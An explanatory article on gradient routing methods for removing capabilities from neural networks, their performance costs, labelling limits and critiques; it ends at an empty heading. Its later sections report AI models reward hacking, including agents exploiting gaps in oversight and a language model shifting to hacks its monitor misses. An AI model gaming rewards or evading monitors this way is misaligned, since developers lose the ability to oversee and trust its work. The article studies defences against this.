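# Limitations and open questions of gradient routing: what Alex Cloud concedes and what critics say

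## What gradient routing is and which weaknesses its authors named at the start

Gradient routing is a method of training neural networks in which the developer decides which parts of the network learn from which data. It is mainly intended for removing unwanted abilities. If everything a language model learns about virology ends up in one known group of neurons, the developer can delete those neurons after training and keep the rest of the model. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024), an October paper that they revised in November. A shorter post, also titled *Gradient Routing* (2024), followed on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum on 6 December.

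Alex Cloud, the lead author, is a statistician who worked on reinforcement learning at Riot Games and Amazon before joining MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), the training programme in which he did this research. He now works on alignment science at Anthropic, according to his MATS profile, *Alex Cloud*. His co-authors were Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, Evžen Wybitul, Joseph Miller and Alexander Matt Turner, and the limitations listed in the paper and the post are the group's joint statement.

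Turner (2024), who supervised the project, argued in *Gradient Routing*, a short talk in October 2024, that penalising a model for showing an ability may only give it an incentive to hide the ability. The group therefore lets the model learn the ability and tries to control where the learning happens.

### Backpropagation with a mask

A neural network passes an input through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, which are among the network's parameters, and outputs a result called its activation. In the forward pass of training, the network makes a prediction and a loss function measures the error. In the backward pass, an algorithm called backpropagation works back from the loss through the layers to compute each parameter's gradient, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed. An optimiser then moves each parameter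 a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Any example can change any parameter, so the developer doesn't control where in the network an ability forms.

Gradient routing leaves the forward pass as it is and multiplies gradients in the backward pass by a mask, a set of weights that the developer chooses for each kind of data. In the sample code that Cloud and colleagues give, the whole intervention is one line per layer:

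`x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()`

Here `act` is the layer's activations, and `detach()` returns the same values but stops gradients from flowing back through them. The two terms always add up to `act`, so the mask does not change the prediction. Only the first term carries a gradient, which the mask scales. A mask value of 1 gives ordinary learning, 0 blocks it, and a negative value reverses it, moving the weights behind that activation in the direction that makes the prediction worse.

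A network with two hidden units shows the effect. Suppose the input is 1, the incoming weights of the two units are 2 and 1, and both outgoing weights are 1. The activations are then 2 and 1, and the output is their sum, 3. Suppose also that the correct answer is 4, the loss is half the squared error, and the step size is 0.1. Ordinary training raises the incoming weights to 2.1 and 1.1 and the outgoing weights to 1.2 and 1.1. If the mask (0, 1) routes the example to the second unit, that unit's incoming weight still rises to 1.1, but the first unit's stays at 2, so what the first unit computes from its input doesn't change.

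The isolation is incomplete, though. The mask stops gradients from flowing back through the first unit's activation, but that unit's outgoing weight comes after the mask and still rises to 1.2. If the developer now deletes the second unit, the network outputs 2.4, whereas the first unit alone would have given 2 before training, so some of what the network learned is still in the part that remains. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes this leakage in the 2024 version and prevents it in a later variant, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), which masks the gradients of the parameters themselves.

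The formal definition covers more than hidden units. It treats the network as a graph of computations in which each node v feeds one or more later nodes u. Write g(v) for the gradient of the loss at node v. Gradient routing computes it as

g(v) = Σ α(v,u) · g(u) · ∂u/∂v,

where the sum runs over all the nodes u that v feeds, and α(v,u) is the mask weight on that connection for the example in question. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary backpropagation. In practice the authors masked only the activations of a few layers and assigned masks to broad classes of data, which keeps the additional computation negligible.

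Older modular designs often separate data in the forward pass too, by sending each kind of text through its own sub-network. Under gradient routing, two sub-networks can learn from different data while both contribute to every prediction. The authors say this causes an effect they call absorption, in which routing some labelled examples to a region makes learning from related unlabelled examples happen there too.

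### Expand, Route, Ablate

The 2024 procedure for removing an ability from a language model is called Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA). It first divides the training text into forget data, which is associated with the ability the developer wants to remove, and retain data, on which the model should still perform well. In the main experiment, Cloud and colleagues used simple children's stories written by a language model. They put any story containing "tree", "forest", "woodland" or one of their plurals into the forget set, which made up a fifth of the training data.

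The first step, Expand, adds neurons with random starting values to chosen layers. This experiment used a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with eight layers. The authors added 64 neurons to each of the first five, in the MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part of the layer where earlier research had located much of a model's factual knowledge.

In the second step, Route, the model trains from scratch to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Retain stories update all parameters, including the new neurons. On selected tokens in forget stories, the new neurons learn at the full rate, while the mask lowers the learning rate of the original neurons in the same layers to as low as −0.75 times the normal rate. The reduction depends on how much more common the token is in forget stories than in retain stories. On a scale from 0 (full routing) to 1 (no routing),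 "tree" scored 0, "bird" 0.585 and "mom" 0.993. The masks apply only to MLP activations in the first five layers, so the other parameters, such as those in the last three layers, still learn from forget stories.

The last step, ablate, deletes the added neurons. This also disturbs predictions on unrelated text, so the authors then fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further) on 64 retain stories. Two training steps or fewer were usually enough.

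They measured the result by the loss on stories the model had not seen in training. This loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, measured in nats. An ordinarily trained model in this experiment had a loss of 1.47 nats on forget stories, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 23% for the correct token. Each additional 0.1 nats lowers that probability by roughly a tenth of its value. Successful removal raises the loss on forget data and leaves the loss on retain data unchanged. They also checked whether the forget loss stayed high after retraining the model on 64 forget stories, because an ability that returns after so little training has only been suppressed.

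ERA's two main rivals are data filtering and post hoc unlearning. Data filtering removes the labelled forget data before training, then trains a model from scratch on the rest. If the labels are complete, the forget data have no influence on the model, so the authors call filtering a gold standard. Post hoc unlearning tries to remove the ability from a finished model. The paper's example is RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which fine-tunes the model so that forget text produces activations close to a random vector, while retain text produces the same activations as before.

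### The experiments of 2024

The paper reports the following tests:

- **Handwritten digits.** The authors trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into 32 numbers and then rebuilds it, and routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of those numbers and 5 to 9 to the other.
- **A steerable language model.** In a model of 303 million parameters they routed the single token "California" to one dimension of the internal activations, and could then push the output towards California by adding a number to that dimension.
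- **Children's stories.** They applied ERA to a 28-million-parameter model and varied the share of forget stories that carried a label.
- **Virology.** In a model of 0.7 billion parameters they routed 20 tokens, among them "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers and then deleted those neurons.
- **A gridworld.** They trained an agent on a 5 by 5 board to reach either of two squares, a diamond or a ghost, routed the learning for each to its own sub-network whenever they could observe which square it had reached, and afterwards switched the ghost sub-network off.

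These are small systems, and later work has used larger ones. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 5 billion parameters with a variant of gradient routing called GRAM. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied another variant, GRAFT, to reinforcement learning in language models of up to 8 billion parameters.

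### The limitations the authors listed

The first limitation *Gradient Routing* lists is the method's sensitivity to settings. Results depended on which data the authors routed, which region they routed it to and what mask weights they used, and this made it hard to balance removal against performance on retain data. An appendix compares choosing these settings to designing a network's architecture, which relies on intuition and small trial runs for each new problem. In the forum version, the authors say that regularisation (an extra training penalty that encourages parts of the network to specialise) also needs tuning. They warn that so much tuning might cost too much on larger models.

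Even after careful tuning, ERA made the model perform worse on retain data. The authors call this "a meaningful hit" in the post and suspect a flaw in how they applied routing to unlearning.

They also expected problems from entanglement, the tendency of a network to learn two capabilities with shared features. Much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon, for instance, is ordinary biology. Cloud and colleagues accept that removing one of two entangled capabilities may necessarily harm the other, and claim only that routing could plausibly reduce that harm. The digit experiment had already shown the problem on a small scale. The two halves of the code separated cleanly only under a heavy penalty on the size of the encoded values, and with other settings the split was measurable but less clean. In the post they argue that imposing a structure that runs against a network's natural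 way of learning has drawbacks whatever the method.

In the language-model experiments, the authors routed gradients token by token and ignored the surrounding words. They found this naive approach surprisingly effective but thought some problems would require masks that depend on whole sequences. They left open how to choose the data to route when the target is a broad capability. *Selective modularity*, a later research agenda from the same project, more bluntly calls the token-by-token approach "inherently limited", since tokens take their meaning from context and a concept such as honesty has no tokens of its own.

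The authors describe the gridworld as simplistic and narrow. Their method there also assumes that an agent still behaves coherently after one of its parts is deleted, which may not hold elsewhere. In an appendix, they explain why this could fail by distinguishing capabilities, such as finding the way to a square, from dispositions, such as the tendency to go there. Capabilities may be too entangled to isolate. Dispositions look easier to isolate, but once one is removed, the rest of the network may have to handle situations it never handled in training, with no guarantee that it will do so well. Further training could repair the behaviour, but it could also change the agent's dispositions again.

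The authors called it "an open question" how routing changes the course of learning. They speculated about an "internal tug of war" in ERA, in which the original neurons learn to make the routed tokens less likely while the added neurons learn to make them more likely. Deleting the added neurons would then raise the forget loss even if no knowledge had moved into them. Preliminary measurements were evidence against this explanation. ERA models had a lower loss on routed forget tokens than a model trained only on retain stories, and a higher loss on unrouted ones. A tug of war should have raised the loss most on the routed tokens. The authors also suspected that naive attempts to give many concepts their own regions would lead to a high training loss.

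The *Gradient Routing* post says that if the whole programme fails, the most likely reason is an alignment tax too high for routed models to compete with ordinarily trained ones. An alignment tax is the performance or computing power that a developer gives up to make a model safer. The authors saw two possible causes. The structure they want may be unnatural for neural networks, in which case other methods of imposing it would also have a high alignment tax, or gradient routing may be an ineffective way to produce it.

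## How much performance routing costs

A high alignment tax will persist under any method if the structure is unnatural for neural networks, but better masks should reduce it if the 2024 masks are just a poor way of imposing that structure.

### Splitting the digits

The digit experiment shows that some separations are unnatural for a network. Cloud and colleagues checked whether the two groups of digits had separated by training an extra decoder that received only the half of the code meant for 5 to 9. This decoder could not influence the code. Its average error per pixel was 0.08 on digits 5 to 9 and 0.32 on digits 0 to 4, for which it produced almost the same image every time.

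The split depended on the heavy L1 penalty on the encoded values, which pushes the encoder to leave out unnecessary information. Without regularisation, the extra decoder did about equally well or equally badly on both groups of digits, depending on the rest of the set-up.

A further test shows why. The authors trained an ordinary autoencoder on digits 5 to 9 alone, without routing or regularisation. Its encoding still held enough information to rebuild digits 0 to 4, which the encoder had never seen, with the same error of 0.08. Learning one group of digits therefore supplies most of what the other requires. Forcing the two groups apart also increases error. With regularisation but no routing, the extra decoder's error was 0.13 on both groups, compared with 0.08 to 0.09 with neither.

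They repeated the experiment with an image classifier on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They routed the first 50 classes to one half of the network's internal channels and the rest to the other half. The split worked, but accuracy on new images fell significantly. Quick checks suggested that the routing, rather than the penalty, caused the drop.

### The children's stories and Cloud's forecast

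In the children's-story experiment, the loss on retain stories rose in proportion to the amount of data the researchers routed. When a LessWrong reader asked how much the method hurts performance, the researchers acknowledged that the damage was large in this experiment, but said that masking parameter gradients instead of activation gradients worked much better. Some of the damage could come from the masks and some from entanglement, since stories with and without trees share most of their vocabulary and grammar. The experiment alone is not enough to separate these causes.

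Another reader, 4gate, asked how model size would affect performance, both on practical tasks and on loss. 4gate warned that developers would be hard to convince if routing hurt performance a lot or if reducing the harm took a lot of tuning. Cloud replied that he did not expect scale to help with images. He called the split the team had asked for "highly unnatural" because threes look like eights and a classifier uses the same edge detectors for many kinds of object. Routing only a few classes and training normally on the others might have reduced the need for a penalty, but the team had not tried it.

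Cloud was more hopeful about language models. He gave about a 40% chance that a small configuration change would make localisation much more stable and reduce the performance loss, both before and after ablation. His colleagues thought this less likely. He saw no point in scaling up without such an improvement. If it came, he expected larger models to need no more tuning than usual, though the method might still turn out mediocre. The team was trying the parameter masks, among other changes, and Cloud called the existing activation masks "far more aggressive".

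4gate answered that subjects people already work on separately, such as software and biology, should be easier to separate than threes and eights. Testing this would probably take models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. 4gate had also suggested applying the method during fine-tuning, which would take less compute, but Cloud reported that the team had tried this with ERA and failed.

### The 2025 research agenda

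Cloud and Goldman-Wetzler conceded in *Selective modularity*, their 2025 research agenda, that the structures that make a model safer may be "prohibitively costly" for its ability to fit its training data. They also described two changes that had already reduced the performance loss in language models.

The first was the parameter masks Cloud had mentioned. An activation mask affects more than the units it covers, because earlier layers learn through those units. Suppose that in the two-unit example from the previous section, an earlier weight of 1 feeds both units. Ordinary training would raise it to 1.3. With the first unit masked, only the gradient through the second unit reaches it, so it rises to just 1.1, as if the first unit had no effect on the output. With parameter masks, the network computes every gradient as usual, and the developer then discards the updates for the protected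 parameters. The remaining parameters receive correct gradients, so the developer can route in more layers with less damage.

The second change was to switch off the removable part occasionally during training, so that the rest of the model learns to work without it. This reduces the jump in retain loss at the final ablation. It needs care when labels are incomplete, because the rest of the model might learn the harmful material.

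The agenda also proposes gates that turn a module's output up or down. If a gate is sometimes nearly closed during training, closing it completely afterwards should disturb the model less. But if the gate is closed while the model trains on harmful text, the module no longer helps with the prediction, so the rest of the network learns the text instead, and closing the gate afterwards may remove less of what was learned.

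### The cost of SGTM

Shilov and colleagues combined both changes in SGTM and tested it on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. They aimed to remove the model's knowledge of biology, a subject that made up 3.7% of the text. In every layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads (the parts that carry information between tokens) and 64 of 4,096 MLP units for biology. Biology articles updated only these reserved parts. They switched the reserved parts off for a random tenth of the other articles. The whole model trained normally on everything else.

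To express the cost in compute, they trained four ordinary models of 34 to 254 million parameters and fitted a curve to their losses:

ℓ = α · C^(−β),

where ℓ is the loss, C is the training compute, and α and β are fitted constants. Reading the curve backwards converts a loss into the compute an ordinary model needs to reach it. A compute penalty of 5% means that an ordinary model could have matched the result with 5% less compute. A negative penalty means that the result was better than the ordinary model's.

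The authors compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, while the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The compute penalties after ablation were:

| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The paper gives SGTM's penalty on general knowledge as 5% in its results section and 6% in its introduction. Its appendix gives both numbers for the same calculation without explaining the difference, which may be due to rounding. The appendix also attributes the 6% to the computation that masking requires. That doesn't fit the calculation, which starts from the final loss and so measures how much less the model learned.

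On general knowledge, the gap between SGTM and filtering is larger than the 5% figure. All the models had the same compute budget, and the filtered ones used the compute saved on biology to train on other subjects. By the paper's compute measure, SGTM's result is worth about 14% less compute than the weak filter's. In a smaller experiment, which removed Spanish from a bilingual model of 64 million parameters, SGTM finished training with the same English loss that a model trained with a 99% accurate filter had reached after 80% of its training. Spanish made up about 60% of the tokens in that experiment, which may explain the larger gap.

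The penalty is largest, at 38%, in the subjects closest to biology (medicine, chemistry and environmental science), as expected from entanglement. Part of it comes from more thorough removal, because articles on those subjects contain biology that the weak filter leaves in. At any given loss on the related sciences, SGTM had a higher loss on biology than either filter.

The clearest evidence about the two causes comes from running the 2024 activation masks on the same task. By the end of training, the model with those masks had only reached the losses that a weakly filtered model reached 20% of the way through, so it needed roughly five times as much training. SGTM reserved the same number of heads and units and lost about 5% against ordinary training. Most of the original performance loss therefore came from the masks, and the change Cloud had given a 40% chance did happen, at least at this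 size.

A looser version of SGTM left some of the masked parameters open to all data. This lowered the retain loss but worsened the overall trade-off between retaining and forgetting. It did improve the full model's biology, which matters to a developer who keeps that model for trusted users. Before ablation, the standard SGTM model had an 85% compute penalty on biology, so it had never learned the subject well. The looser version cut this penalty to 30%, and was 1% better than the ordinary model on general knowledge and 3% worse on related sciences. After ablation, its biology penalty was 88%, somewhat below the filters' 95% and 96%.

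### GRAM and the price of several models

GRAM addresses a different problem, in which a developer wants to give some users access to a model's knowledge of virology, others its knowledge of cybersecurity, and most users neither. In each layer, Roland and colleagues add one small MLP per sensitive subject, called an auxiliary module, beside the main MLP. The layer's output is the sum of the outputs of the main MLP and whichever modules are switched on.

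When the model trains on virology text, the main MLP and the virology module both contribute to the prediction. The module always learns from this text, but the shared part of the model learns from it only with a probability the developer sets. On general text, called core data, the shared part always learns, and a random module is sometimes active too, so that the model can work with or without it.

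The GRAM paper reports performance as a compute ratio. This is the compute an ordinary model had used when it reached the tested model's loss, divided by the compute of the ordinary model's full training run. A ratio of 1 means equal performance, and 0.94 means that the tested model performs like the ordinary one after 94% of its training. These ratios are not strictly comparable with SGTM's penalties, which refer to complete training runs of different sizes rather than points within a single run. GRAM's ratios may also understate the performance penalty, because the learning rate falls towards the end of the run, which usually lowers the loss quickly. A shorter run with the same fall in learning rate at the end might match the loss of a model with a ratio of 0.94 using much less than 94% of the compute.

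The first test used models of 26 million parameters and children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. On core data, GRAM scored 0.94 and filtering 0.96, with error margins of 0.03 and 0.015, so the experiment shows no clear difference. With a larger share of the data going to modules, GRAM's core ratio was about 0.88, and it stayed there as the number of topics rose from 4 to 20. The 2024 paper had predicted a high training loss if developers naively gave many concepts their own regions, but in this test the number of regions made little difference.

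The 800-million-parameter experiment used 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. 4gate had proposed a similar division by subject. GRAM's core performance ratio was roughly equal to filtering's, which averaged 0.99. GRAM had a shorter training run to compensate for its extra parameters, so the ratio already accounts for the compute used to train them. In use, a model with one module switched on still has up to 10% more active MLP parameters than an ordinary one.

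Some of the remaining performance loss came from the batching procedure. Each update summed gradients from several small batches, and at first all the batches in an update had to follow the same routing. At 200 million parameters, mixing them raised GRAM's core ratio from 0.94 to 0.99 and the ordinary model's from 0.95 to 1, so routing itself accounted for only about 0.01 of the loss with or without mixing. These were single runs, and the 800-million-parameter models still used the older procedure.

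The fivefold saving is a comparison with training five filtered models, one without any of the four subjects and four with one subject each. GRAM produces all five versions in one run. A developer who needs only one restricted model saves nothing, because one filtered model also takes one run. LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights trained on each sensitive subject after the main model is trained without it, gave the same saving and performed similarly at 800 million parameters. GRAM did better when several subjects were switched on at once.

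### Do shared parameters always win?

The most general objection to the cost came from a reader called shash42, who told Cloud that gradient routing might make models significantly worse and so never be adopted for frontier models. The argument has four premises:

1. Gradient routing is a form of modular training.
2. Earlier forms of modular training never caught on.
3. They failed because a single combined model can share its parameters in the best way, and so always performs better.
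4. AI companies will not adopt a method that makes their leading models significantly worse.

Gradient routing is less strictly modular than older designs such as DEMix, which uses only one subject's expert network per layer for each prediction. In the children's-story test by Roland and colleagues, DEMix had a core ratio of 0.25, compared with GRAM's 0.94. They attribute DEMix's low ratio to its lack of a shared core, which forces every expert to learn basic language separately. This supports shash42's point about sharing, but GRAM's ratio shows that a routed model can keep most of the benefit.

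Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, are modular and widely used, so the historical premise that modularity has not caught on is too broad. But their routers learn where to send each token, and the resulting experts don't reliably correspond to subjects. Modularity in which the developer assigns the subjects has not caught on.

Sharing improves the model but weakens the removal. When Roland and colleagues let the shared part learn from every batch on the sensitive topics instead of none, the core ratio rose from 0.90 to 0.97 and the ratio on topics they wanted to keep rose from 0.88 to 1.04. The ratio on topics they wanted to remove also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89. The 1.04 means that a model with modules slightly outperformed the combined model on the topics they wanted to keep, so modules don't always reduce performance. A developer who has to remove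 a subject can't use the combined model as it stands, and the realistic alternative is often a filtered model, which gives up some sharing too.

It is harder to test whether companies would accept the remaining loss of performance. Shilov and colleagues note that leading developers increasingly filter their training data, so they already make some sacrifices for safety before a model is finished. But Roland and colleagues list the effort and complexity of using GRAM in production among its limitations, and they state in their July 2026 post that Anthropic has not applied it to its production models.

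### The tenfold doubt

A later reviewer of the 2024 LessWrong post was unsure whether methods like gradient routing could ever have an alignment tax below 10x, but thought that much could still be done, for example by combining them with DEMix. GRAM is such a combination.

If the reviewer meant compute, a tenfold tax corresponds to a compute ratio of 0.1. In the Wikipedia experiment, even the 2024 masks had a smaller tax, at about 5x. SGTM's was about 1.05x on general knowledge and 1.6x on the sciences related to biology. GRAM's core ratio of 0.94 is equivalent to about 1.06x. Roland and colleagues also found core performance close to the ordinary model's at up to 5 billion parameters. A tax below 10x is therefore possible for removing a few well-defined subjects from models of this size.

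These measurements all use prediction loss, and a small difference in loss could hide a larger one on particular tasks. GRAFT, the variant for reinforcement learning, did lower task performance. Roland and colleagues don't know how instruction tuning and other later training would affect a model with modules. The ratios also don't account for the work of tuning. GRAM used different settings for the stories and the scientific data. An extreme setting for how often modules are active on general text lowered the core ratio to 0.79 after the modules were removed.

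The biggest gap in the evidence is how much performance a model would lose if a widespread subject were removed. *Selective modularity* describes a hypothetical physics assistant that knows nothing about human society or its own situation, but notes that information about human society runs all through the training data, often in subtle ways. The sensitive subjects in the Wikipedia and 800-million-parameter experiments made up less than 4% of the text, so neither experiment gives an estimate of that loss.

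## What happens when only some of the data is labelled

Before developers can route or filter a subject, they have to find the text about it. Training sets are too large for people to read, so developers rely on keyword lists and small classifiers, which miss some relevant text and flag some harmless text. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that finds 98% of the hazardous text, but only 44% of the text it flags is hazardous. Filtering with it removes more than 8% of the training data.

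According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), sample-efficient models might learn from just a few mislabelled examples, which is partly why good labels are expensive. The same paper describes token classifiers that need only a small fraction of pretraining compute to run, so labels may become cheaper. A developer with one subject to remove would have little reason to prefer routing to filtering if the labels were complete. The case for routing with incomplete labels depends on absorption.

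### How absorption is supposed to work

Cloud and colleagues proposed absorption as a hypothesis with three steps:

1. Routing a limited set of examples to a region creates features there that are relevant to a broader task.
2. Those features then contribute to predictions on related examples that nobody routed, which reduces the error on them.
3. Since little error remains, the rest of the network does not learn the same features.

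An invented model with two weights illustrates the idea. Its prediction is w_r + w_f, where the developer keeps w_r and will delete w_f. Both weights start at 0, and the correct answer on forget data is 1. Suppose labelled examples, which update only w_f, have already raised it to 0.9. The error on unlabelled examples is then only 0.1, and because their gradient is the same for both weights, they add about 0.05 to each. Deleting w_f leaves a prediction of about 0.05. If the developer instead filters out the labelled examples and trains w_r alone on the unlabelled ones, w_r reaches 1.

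The 0.05 figure depends on the labelled examples coming first. If equal numbers of labelled and unlabelled examples are mixed together from the start, every example updates w_f but only half of them update w_r, so the weights end at about 0.67 and 0.33. Deleting w_f then leaves 0.33, still well below 1.

Absorption fails if the labelled and unlabelled cases share no features. Suppose the unlabelled examples depend on another pair of weights, v_r and v_f, which the labelled examples left at 0. Training then raises each to 0.5, and deleting one leaves the other at 0.5. In a real network the retained part is usually much larger than the removable part, so it would probably keep more than half.

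The removable part must also be active when the model trains on unlabelled data. In DEMix, unlabelled forget data go to the retain expert alone, so the forget expert cannot reduce the error on them. In *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, Nardo (2025) adds that the removable part must be large enough to hold the knowledge, or the model must store some of it elsewhere.

Nardo argued that training doesn't push a model to duplicate knowledge it can already draw on from the designated region. A commenter called the gears to ascension thought this was the key claim and doubted it. Gradients that flow back through the designated weights could teach the same thing to earlier layers, which the developer keeps. The commenter estimated a 63% or so chance that the network would still learn significantly more of the bad behaviour than under filtering, then added in an edit that experiments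 on the question already existed. Earlier layers could still learn the behaviour this way, because unlabelled examples update the whole network in ERA, SGTM and GRAM.

### Labels missing at random

In the children's-story experiment, Cloud and colleagues left a random share of the forget stories unlabelled and treated them as retain data. They trained at least five models for each setting. At every level of partial labelling, ERA raised the forget loss more than filtering did, and it was still higher after a brief retraining on forget stories. Nardo puts the increase at about 0.5 nats for ERA and 0.3 for filtering with half the forget stories labelled, and about 0.25 and 0.15 with a quarter labelled. ERA's effect shrank as fewer stories were labelled, so absorption made up for only some of the missing labels.

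Some of ERA's increase in forget loss may be general damage to the model. The increase is measured from the forget loss before deletion, so it excludes any harm the routed model already had but includes harm from the deletion itself.

Unless every forget story was labelled, deleting DEMix's forget expert lowered the loss on forget stories, the opposite of the intended effect. The retain expert had trained on many more stories, including the unlabelled forget stories, and predicted forget stories better than the forget expert did.

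Labels can also be too narrow, as when a developer labels only a few words to stand for a whole topic. When Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to one dimension, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". In the virology experiment, after deletion and some retraining, the loss on virology text was 0.18 nats above its original level, compared with 0.03 on general text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens lowered the virology figure only to 0.17, so the effect extended to other words. After a reader's criticism, the team changed the retraining procedure, which reduced the virology figure to about 0.1.

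### Measuring what leaks

Shilov and colleagues measured how much the parameters that remain after deletion learn from missed forget data. They used the bilingual stories, with Spanish as the forget data. They first trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, which gave a curve relating the number of Spanish tokens to the loss on Spanish. They then looked up the loss of an SGTM model on that curve.

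In one SGTM run, 20% of the Spanish text had no label, which came to 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The authors call the ratio of these numbers leakage:

965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.007.

Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a filtered model is an ordinary model trained on whatever the filter missed. For the largest SGTM model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish data unlabelled. Smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, leaked more. If that trend continued, routing would tolerate missed labels better as models grew. The SGTM paper predicts that filtering would tolerate them less well, citing research in which the number of malicious training examples needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew.

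These figures may be too favourable. After deletion, a model can have a high loss on Spanish just because it assigns very low probabilities to Spanish words, even if it still knows something about the language. The researchers correct for this elsewhere in the paper by recalibrating the probabilities after deletion, but they left out the correction here to simplify the comparison between model sizes, so the true leakage may be higher. Spanish also has many words that English lacks, which probably makes the two languages easier to separate than, say, hazardous and ordinary biology.

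The researchers tested for absorption more directly by giving new examples, without any masks, to an SGTM model trained with perfect labels. For each example, they divided the size of the gradient by the size of the parameters, separately for the forget and retain parameters. Spanish examples produced much larger relative gradients in the forget parameters than English examples did. The Spanish examples' relative gradients were also larger in the forget parameters than in the retain parameters. The researchers take this as confirmation of absorption.

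The evidence is weaker for the parameters that the developer keeps. English examples produced only slightly larger gradients in those parameters than Spanish examples did. The authors suggest that the direction of the gradients may matter as well as their size. The model had also learned to separate the languages by training on fully labelled data, so the test does not show how the separation develops when labels are missing.

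Roland and colleagues tested GRAM with labels on only half the training data. On unlabelled text, they switched on every module and let all parameters learn. After deletion, GRAM's compute ratio on the sensitive subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA adapters (lower means better removal). Its performance on general text remained competitive, so general damage is unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers attribute the difference to absorption but say they have not investigated this directly.

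### The gridworld and its critics

When labels are missing at random, the labelled examples are representative of the unlabelled ones and probably share most of their features. But real classifiers also make systematic errors, such as always missing one kind of case. Reinforcement learning makes this worse, because a model that gets rewards for undetected misbehaviour will produce more of it.

Cloud has argued in a LessWrong comment that structuring a model's internals "gives us more control over how models generalize limited supervision". The 2024 gridworld experiment, in which the researchers wanted the agent to reach the diamond and not the ghost, was an early test of this. At the start of each episode, each of these two squares had a fixed probability of being under oversight. If the agent reached a square that was not under oversight, the training procedure recorded that it had reached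 one of the two squares, but not which one. The agent could see which squares were under oversight, so it could learn to behave well only on those.

The agent had two sub-networks, called experts, and a gate that set how much each contributed. When the agent reached a square under oversight, Cloud and colleagues updated only the matching expert and trained the gate to favour it. Otherwise they updated the whole network as usual.

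The researchers compared gradient routing with two baselines. One trained only on episodes whose outcome they could observe and never learned the task properly. The other, naive training, gave a reward of −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching any other square. It produced an agent that avoided ghosts under oversight but went to nearby ghosts without it. Routing worked to some extent with oversight as low as 1%. At 5%, it did about as well as the baselines did with six times as much.

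In the April LessWrong post *Interpreting Gradient Routing's Scalable Oversight Experiment*, makataomu (2026) questioned the comparison between naive training and routing. When makataomu repeated the experiment, the naive agent improved at first, then got worse as it learned to exploit the gaps in oversight. A simple remedy is early stopping, in which the researcher sets aside some of the supervised episodes, tests the agent on them during training and keeps the version that scores best. With early stopping, naive training performed mostly on par with routing. At 1% oversight it did slightly worse, because even its best version fell short of routing's peak.

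Early stopping also has a weakness, as makataomu acknowledges, because the episodes set aside must represent the situations the agent will later face. This is easy to arrange on a small board and much harder in a complex task. The result still undermines the claim that routing clearly beats simple alternatives in the gridworld, but it does not affect the finding that the two experts specialised.

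The post also disputes the description of the experiment as scalable oversight. It uses that term for methods such as debate, which help people judge work they could not judge alone. In the gridworld, the researchers have a few reliable rewards and many unreliable ones, which is closer to semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The disagreement is partly about definitions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that Cloud and colleagues cite for the term, lists semi-supervised reinforcement learning as one approach to scalable oversight.

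None of the 2024 authors had replied under the post by the end of May 2026. The GRAFT paper, which Cloud and Turner co-advised, later described the gridworld as "a toy setting" with a network of 273,000 parameters.

### GRAFT and monitors with blind spots

In October 2026, Ward and colleagues applied gradient routing to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developer did not intend. Their monitor, a program that flags reward hacking, consistently missed certain kinds of it. If the developer penalises whatever the monitor flags, the model can learn the kinds of hacking that the monitor misses.

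GRAFT starts from a pretrained model, freezes it and adds two sets of neurons to each layer, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. Both are active while the model attempts a task. If the monitor flags the attempt, only the forget adapter learns from it, at double strength. The doubling makes up for the retain adapter not learning. Without it, the monitor would act as a mild penalty on the behaviour it detects. Unflagged attempts update both adapters. The retain adapter also trains alone in a separate "anchor" environment, ideally one where hacking is impossible. After training, the developer deletes the forget adapter.

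The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on arithmetic puzzles that allowed three kinds of hack, one of which the monitor detected. Penalising that hack eliminated it, but the model then used another on about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, the hack rate after deletion was 1.6%, down from 4.7% before training, and the share of puzzles solved was roughly 16 percentage points higher. With the same two adapters but no routing, the model still hacked on about 22% of attempts.

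The authors also fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions, without reinforcement learning. Half of the sessions contained hacking, and a random fifth of those were labelled. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told it to hack. The GRAFT model never hacked, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data hacked on about 30% of tasks. Without the prompt, almost every method had a low hack rate, and the two-adapter model without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT. The authors trained only one model per method. Because the missing labels were random, their largest experiment does not test systematic gaps in the labels either.

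wassname, in a 2026 LessWrong post that the GRAFT paper cites, tried routing without labelled attempts by using steering vectors (directions in the model's activations) to initialise two adapters, with partial success.

### Where GRAFT falls short

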